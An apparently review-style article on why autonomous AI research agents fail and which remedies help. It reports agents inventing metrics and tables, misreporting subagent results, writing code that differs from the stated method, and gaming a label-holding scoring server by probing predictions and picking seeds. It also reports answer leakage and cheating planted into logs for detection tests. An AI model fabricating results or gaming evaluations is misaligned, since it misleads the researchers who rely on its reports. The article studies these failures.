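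| Invented results | Yes | Real outputs are usually on disk | Untested | Rates vary widely by model | Missing checks | Moderate |

Forgotten settings are the clearest case of lost coherence. In the Lossfunk study, the coding agent made up its own values even though the planned ones were on disk. The best test of restoring lost information is the email experiment, where restating the lost instruction prevented more than half of the violations that followed compaction. Nobody has published an equally direct test on a research run, so confidence is less than high.

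The AutoResearchEval judge found code that differed from the described method in 72.1 per cent of runs, with rates from 54 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 87 per cent for Qwen3.7-Max. No run had more than four hours for the research. Some agents whose code differed may have followed their planned method and described it badly, rather than replacing it. In 33.9 per cent of runs, the agent also found useful knowledge and didn't apply it. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, located the paper behind its task, described the paper's method as a "well-defined, replicable design", and then used a different measure of its own. It had the information at one point, but only a replay with a shorter history could show whether it would then have used the method.

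Agents also settled early in runs too short for much forgetting. The judge found that 23.0 per cent of runs were clearly stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses, and 16.1 per cent gave up too soon. One agent was scored on its average across six related problems. The log shows it knew that one problem, at −12.1, was dragging the average down. It tried to improve that score and failed, then put its remaining effort into raising another from 0.38 to 0.79, although it was already beating the published result there. This added only 0.07 to the average. Since the agent knew where the large loss was, this was poor judgment about where to direct its effort.

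The CRUX rerun kept the instructions in view throughout, but it also changed the model and the scaffold, so it is unclear whether losing sight of the instructions causes early settling. The rerun gives clearer evidence about weak experiments, which occurred even with the instructions in view.

An AutoResearchEval run shows that an agent can design a weak experiment even when it has forgotten little. The agent, MiniMax-M3, compared a simple model with a neural network at forecasting energy demand. It gave only the simple model the demand from previous hours, and the network did eight times worse. A comment in the code stated that only the simple model would receive these figures. The agent's own analysis later found that demand in the previous hour was the strongest predictor.

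The cause of repetition is the hardest to determine, because a system may repeat itself when it is short of ideas or when it has lost the record of its earlier attempts.

How often agents invent results depends strongly on the model. The judge found made-up metrics, tables or charts in three of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max, on the same tasks and in the same scaffold. Agents can also invent results without a long history. In the CRUX runs, subagents, which start with an empty context window, invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five. Lost coherence can still contribute to invented results through a faulty summary.

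### Three readings of the same failures

Researchers disagree about what connects these failures. Those who blame limited coherence can fairly object that much of the evidence against their view comes from short runs. The chemistry agents made at most 40 model calls, and AutoResearchEval stopped after four hours. Such tests show that agents can ignore evidence and design weak experiments without a long history, but they can't reveal failures that take days to appear. Self-correction may also depend on coherence, because an agent can't use an old result to revise a claim unless it can consider both together.

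Fei and colleagues favour the explanation that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning the ability to check their results against the evidence, revise them when they don't hold up, and question whether the method was sound. This explains uncorrected flaws better than forgetting does, since the agent has usually just written the flaw down. It also fits the CRUX agents, which answered serious criticism by adding caveats. But those agents did correct individual results, so they don't lack the ability altogether. The explanation is hard to test because it is broad enough to account for almost any of the 45 patterns.

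The third explanation is that agents lack judgment or creativity. Recognising a bad idea doesn't help an agent that can't think of a good one. Fei and colleagues partly agree, noting that a scaffold could block a report whose result is described as uninterpretable in its own review, but can't flag a second hypothesis that the agent never considered. The CRUX researchers, who disagree about the cause, also list short-sightedness and functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the usual use of a thing.

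Training could produce such weaknesses. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues argue that models' training text leaves out failed experiments and the unwritten know-how of laboratory work, and that later training on preferences pushes models' answers towards consensus. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test these claims. Both supervisors of the chemistry study, who blamed the models and not the scaffolds, are among its co-authors. But the group also recommends giving agents a lasting record of their beliefs and changing objectives, so they evidently don't see the explanations as mutually exclusive.

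The three readings make different predictions about a run that restarts from just before a failure:

| Change to the restarted run | If this alone helps, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| The reviewer puts the original plan and earlier results back into the context | Limited coherence |
| The scaffold makes the agent fix any serious flaw it has named before it can finish | Missing self-correction |
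| An expert supplies a better hypothesis or experimental design | Poor judgment or creativity |

None of these studies compared all three changes on the same failures. In the heating and cooling study, restoring information probably wouldn't have helped, because the agent already had its own damning review. Making it act on that review might have been enough, since it only had to retrain the network or add a simple baseline. The CRUX detector agent, by contrast, would have needed a new idea.

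## Which remedies work, and what they show about causes

A remedy can also test what caused a failure. If an agent is given a complete record of its earlier decisions and still designs weak experiments, lost records weren't the cause. A remedy that works is harder to interpret, because most remedies change several things at once. A restart, for example, clears a crowded context window but also gives the agent a second try, which may succeed by luck.

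| Remedy | What it supplies | If the failure remains, an unlikely cause is |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting records | Earlier decisions and results | Lost information |
| Predictions fixed in advance | A standard the agent can't change after seeing the result | Reinterpreting results to fit |
| Fresh restarts | A context window without the accumulated history | A long or misleading history |
| Human checkpoints | Advice from someone who knows the field | A lack of direction |
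| Outside checks | A verdict the agent doesn't control | Errors that nobody had pointed out |

### Lasting records

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent keeps its records under version control and can add to them but not rewrite them. The agent commits each plan before running the experiments that use it, and stores each claim with its evidence and a note on whether the claim is exploratory. A single script can then regenerate every reported number, table and figure without calling a language model. The session logs Trehan and Chopra introduced were also append-only, but a log alone can't regenerate a result.

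*YouRA* (2026) compares its system, which is built around lasting records, with the 2025 AI Scientist and another system, MLR-Agent. Two analysers agreed that 27 of 30 YouRA papers used real data, compared with 17 for the AI Scientist and 11 for MLR-Agent. An automated audit also counted invented methods, results and citations, along with mathematical errors. After correction for false alarms, the estimates were 317 faults for YouRA, 298 for the AI Scientist and 429 for MLR-Agent. The gap between YouRA and the AI Scientist could easily be due to chance. The comparison shows that a system designed to preserve evidence can still make many unsupported claims. It doesn't show what happens when a system has no records, because the AI Scientist also stores every experiment.

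Records also help more when agents can browse them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried three ways for parallel agents to share their findings. Copying all the findings into each agent's workspace worked better than a keyword search or a remote search tool, because an agent could come across results it wouldn't have known to look for. They observed this in development runs, not a controlled test, but it fits the Lossfunk cases in which the right file existed and the agent never opened it.

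### Predictions fixed before the results

An agent that makes no prediction before seeing its results can often interpret them as a success. If it tests a useless change under six conditions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of showing a false gain, at least one will show a gain 26 per cent of the time. The agent can then present that condition as the one that mattered. A prediction written in advance prevents this if the agent can't edit it.

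Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, used such predictions in a system that trains a simulated four-legged robot to cross a room full of obstacles. Their earlier system had drifted, by which they mean it kept refining its best configuration instead of testing new explanations. In the new system, each experiment has a card on which the agents record the reason for the experiment, the expected result and the outcome that would falsify the hypothesis before training starts. The agents can't change these entries once the experiment runs. Afterwards, they add the result, an analysis and the next open question.

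The system can also consult a model of the user's research taste, called kkanbu, which stores one researcher's values and ways of reasoning as a network. Agents consult it at four points in each experiment, for example when choosing what to test. To find out what it added, Zhang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without it across eleven parallel streams of research:

| | With the taste model | Without it |
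|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Falsified hypotheses, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Breaches of the rules for fair comparison | None | None |
| Best trained policy, scored out of 100 | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adapted a policy after training | 5 | 0 |

Neither version drifted. One stream without the taste model recorded an improvement of 2.6 points as a failure because its card had required 3.

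The best trained policy came from the version without the taste model, after two failed experiments. The first tried to make the robot's behaviour more consistent but halved its steering response to obstacles. The second gave the network more capacity. The agents traced both failures to the demonstrations the robot was learning from, in which the expert program never moved sideways in about 8.65 million frames. They added sidestepping and braking to the demonstrations, and the retrained policy scored 91.0. These agents used their failures to find a better experiment, whereas the CRUX agents had responded to failed tests by retreating to safer claims.

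The version with the taste model scored highest, at 92.4. It added a filter to a finished policy to keep the robot from steering into obstacles. Zhang and colleagues list this result separately because it involved no training, and they caution that they used the test conditions to choose the best of five filter settings.

The taste model broadened the search but didn't raise the scores, which suggests that a lack of research taste wasn't holding them down. This result is uncertain because a different researcher operated each version. The cards and the scoring rule also already reflected much of the user's taste, so both versions had some of what the taste model was meant to supply.

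The comparison can't show whether the cards prevented drift, because both versions used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that structure alone was enough, but their only example of drift is the earlier system, which also lacked the new system's specialised agents. A direct test would keep everything else the same and let one version edit its predictions after seeing the results. The high rate of falsified hypotheses shows that the agents reported their failures, but it doesn't settle the question either, because agents that predict badly will also falsify most of their hypotheses.

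The study offers clearer evidence about repetition. Without the taste model, the streams couldn't see each other's failures. About seven of them separately worked out that the demonstrations were at fault before one acted on it, and three streams ran a total of four experiments on the same braking reward. With the taste model, a failure in one stream changed the design of another within a day. This suggests that much of the repetition happened because the streams had no shared records. Zhang and colleagues credit the taste model with carrying lessons between streams, but its contents were frozen before the run and it kept no memory between sessions. The lesson must have reached the second stream some other way, perhaps in an agent's question or through the researcher operating the system.

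### Sibyl's attempt to turn failures into procedures

A system can record a lesson and still repeat the mistake. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Sibyl-AutoResearch* that in early runs their system, Sibyl, saved useful warnings in files but didn't change its next plan. They now count a lesson as learned only if the files link a signal from one trial to a later change in behaviour.

Sibyl sorts the problems it finds into categories and adds the lessons to the instructions of the agents that need them. Its memory holds 416 recurring problems. The 212 about experiments go to the agents that plan and run experiments. Repeated problems can also lead to changes in the scaffold, such as a new check that blocks the next stage. The writing agents work from a list of validated claims and can't present a pilot result as a general finding.

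In one project, Sibyl spent 54 minutes on a pilot of a caching method before finding its 15.2-fold overhead. A ten-minute speed test could have revealed the problem, and this lesson went into Sibyl's rules for using computing time. In another project, a review found an unstable algorithm, corrupted control experiments and hidden negative results. In the next iteration, Sibyl repaired the algorithm, ran nine stability tests, compared the paper with the raw logs and narrowed its claim.

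Wang and colleagues identified eight such conversions by hand. The median delay between signal and change was one iteration, and the longest was three. They didn't count the lessons that Sibyl failed to use, so the success rate is unknown. They also don't claim that Sibyl outperforms other systems. The early runs are still evidence that storing a lesson may not be enough to change what an agent does. Counting how often each problem returned after Sibyl changed its procedure would show whether the changes worked.

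Sibyl also shows why a better draft is a poor sign that a remedy is working. In one failed replication, the writing score rose while duplicate result files and a missing control undermined the evidence.

### Fresh restarts

A restart either returns a run to a saved state or starts a new session with an empty context window and a summary of the earlier work. Restoring a saved state is most useful when someone knows which step went wrong. For example, the *DiscoveryAgent* team undid the work its system had done while it had access to test data.

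*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) built this kind of rollback into a task in which an agent had to create a benchmark for other research agents. The benchmark had to be valid but hard, so lower scores from those agents were better. The agent had ten rounds, and each one started from the hardest version that had passed an AI quality review. In one run, round five produced the hardest tasks so far, but the reviewer judged them infeasible. The agent went back to the version from round three, and by round eight it had a valid benchmark that was even harder than round five's.

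Rollback did less for a run that had stalled. The agent was building a benchmark of software bugs that make a model train badly without causing a crash. After five rounds, the model Muse Spark still scored above 92 out of 100 on it. Li and colleagues then split the run into two continuations. The unaided one, which still started each round from its best accepted version, lowered the score only to 88.1.

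Agents that start with an empty context window can also return to familiar ideas. When Wen and colleagues started nine agents without assigning them research directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training. They could read each other's findings, so they may have converged by copying. Giving each agent a different, loosely described direction kept the ideas varied and led to a higher final score.

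### Human checkpoints

In the stalled benchmark run, the second continuation received three instructions from a person:

- give the agents being tested a job that takes several hours
- build each task from complete source files instead of excerpts
- grade a repair by how the repaired code behaves

None of these changed what the benchmark was meant to measure. The scores on the best valid version from each continuation were:

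| Model attempting the benchmark | Agent continued alone | Agent received advice |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron, which gave the agent no feedback | 83.8 | 48.8 |

Both continuations had the same history and source material, so lost information probably doesn't explain the gap. The agent seems to have needed better ideas about how to design the tasks. But Li and colleagues ran only one continuation of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance. They also didn't try a third continuation that only restated the original plan.

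Advice given before a run helped most when it was detailed. Without any human direction, the agent chose its own subject and produced a benchmark on which Muse Spark scored 90. With one sentence asking for a benchmark about authors' replies to peer reviewers, the score was 84.4. With a detailed specification and hand-picked sources, it was 43.5. Li and colleagues supplied the specification and the sources together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

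This remedy still depends on a person noticing that the run has stalled and knowing what to change. A checkpoint where someone only approves the next step may not help much, because the agent in this test needed specific advice.

### Why Kosmos became a collaborator

Kosmos changed in 2026 from a system that worked alone after one prompt to one that works with the scientist throughout. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) recall in *How We Built Kosmos* that the old version worked for days, although the 2025 paper gave a limit of 12 hours. The new version is a persistent agent that keeps the world model and writes its own code. It discusses the approach with the scientist, responds to feedback and can build a web page showing its progress. It can start subagents that share its files, for example to explore ten hypotheses at once. It can also email the scientist about a relevant paper a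 day after giving an answer.

White and colleagues explain that language models had become good enough at writing code to replace specialised tools. The old version could also do far more work than a question needed. When someone asked whether they could take two Claritin allergy tablets in one day, it used patents and clinical trials to build a complex model of how the body processes the drug. A short conversation could have established how much detail the person wanted.

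Neither reason is about losing track of earlier work. A scientist who stays involved could stop Kosmos from pursuing the spurious correlations that its developers had noticed in longer runs. But White and colleagues don't report whether the new version is more accurate. Even if it is, it would be unclear which change was responsible, because the tools and the scientist's role changed together.

### Outside checks and the 936-agent experiment

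The largest test of agents checking each other's research is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace and produced 936 studies. People supplied the topics, budgets and hardware but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most studies used language models small enough for others to rerun the experiments.

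A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from these files, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. Negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, which may have made it easier to admit a mistake.

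A ledger can prevent an agent from attaching a number to the wrong experiment, but the experiment itself may be faulty. The agents founded a journal, whose editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each:

- a program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

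After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent.

Referees that read only the text were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts were faulty, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that a draft was faulty only from 50 to 52 per cent. An editor also turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, which showed whether each one refuted a paper's main finding. About half of the 156 major criticisms did, as did a fifth of the 120 minor ones.

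Access to the complete log doesn't make a language model a reliable checker either. Li and colleagues gave models the logs of 169 research runs that contained cheating, such as training on test data. The median log had 264 commands, and usually only one or a few of them were part of the cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms. Li and colleagues had planted the cheating in 128 of the logs, so models may perform differently on natural cases.

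The checks in the 936-agent experiment also missed mistakes of interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent treated this as proof that there was no effect, a mistake that is possible even when all the numbers are correct.

The preprint also compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (training models on new tasks without losing old skills) with 166 human-written papers from leading conferences. About 20 per cent of the agents' studies introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90 per cent of the human papers. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 11 per cent of the agents' studies and 76 per cent of the human papers.

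This comparison favours people, because conferences select for novelty and nobody selected the agents' studies that way. In a blinded comparison with 202 matched human preprints, two AI judges rated the agents' studies only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. But according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured replication process.

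Missing records are unlikely to explain the shortage of ideas among Wen and colleagues' undirected agents, since the agents shared their papers, code and data. The way they shared results may have contributed. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores explored less and converged on whichever approach was ahead early on.

### Long efforts that succeeded

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem with a clear score. The agents had to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, and they were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weaker model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97 per cent in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

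People chose the problem, designed the score, prepared the data and gave each agent a different direction. The agents chose their own methods and experiments. In development runs, a fixed sequence of research steps had worked worse than no set workflow, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had tested an idea on a small scale. So adding structure to a scaffold does not always help.

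The outside check was a remote server that held the correct labels and returned only scores, but agents found ways to exploit it. They changed a single prediction to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. They also trained with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next generation. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, part of their high score may come from fitting the test data.

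Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on other datasets. The best one worked for both mathematics and coding, the other only for mathematics. They also tried one of the leading methods in Anthropic's production training, but it gave no clear improvement. In a later study, Anthropic used research agents to find training methods that reduce failures such as deception. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate audit of the model's behaviour.

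The main graph tracks the best score so far, which can't fall even if later experiments get worse, so the 800 hours aren't evidence that the agents avoided degradation. When the score is reliable, a run can succeed despite many bad steps by keeping its best result and discarding the rest.

Google DeepMind's proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture was checked more strictly. In some number systems, whole numbers can factor into primes in more than one way, and the class group measures how far unique factorisation fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of these groups. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, reports that the multi-agent system Cogentic generated the arguments for the case in which the average is exactly 2. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), from the Chinese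 technology outlet 新智元, adds that Cogentic also translated the main theorems into the proof-checking language Lean, which accepted them.

The mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. Cohen and Lenstra had supplied the conjecture, so the agents had an exact statement to prove. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before it. If an agent drops a condition halfway through a proof, the mistake can waste time but can't become a hidden premise of the finished theorem.

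Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a gap between the two in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication. A correct proof may also be hard to understand. Torres reports that mathematicians have started a project to extract a readable argument from a machine-checked proof that nobody yet understands.

Exact checks also helped a more loosely organized group of agents succeed. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that shared a goal but had no central coordinator or fixed sequence of work. They obtained new results on five problems, including an arrangement of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11-dimensional space. A program can check such an arrangement without information about how the agents found it.

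Laboratory science rarely has such a quick check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to compare Peltz's choices with Co-Scientist's, but the tests showed which candidates deserved more work.

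A search of existing biological data would raise harder questions about checking and human help. Suppose hundreds of agents search DNA databases for a day and report a new enzyme system. A database search can identify candidate genes, but finding out what they do takes laboratory experiments.

If another laboratory had already found the same enzyme system but not published it, and the two groups worked independently, the overlap would make it more likely that the system is real. If people told the agents where to look, the search is weaker evidence of research judgment. Such a search would also provide little evidence of coherence over several days, because hundreds of agents can search separate parts of a database without any of them keeping track of a long argument.
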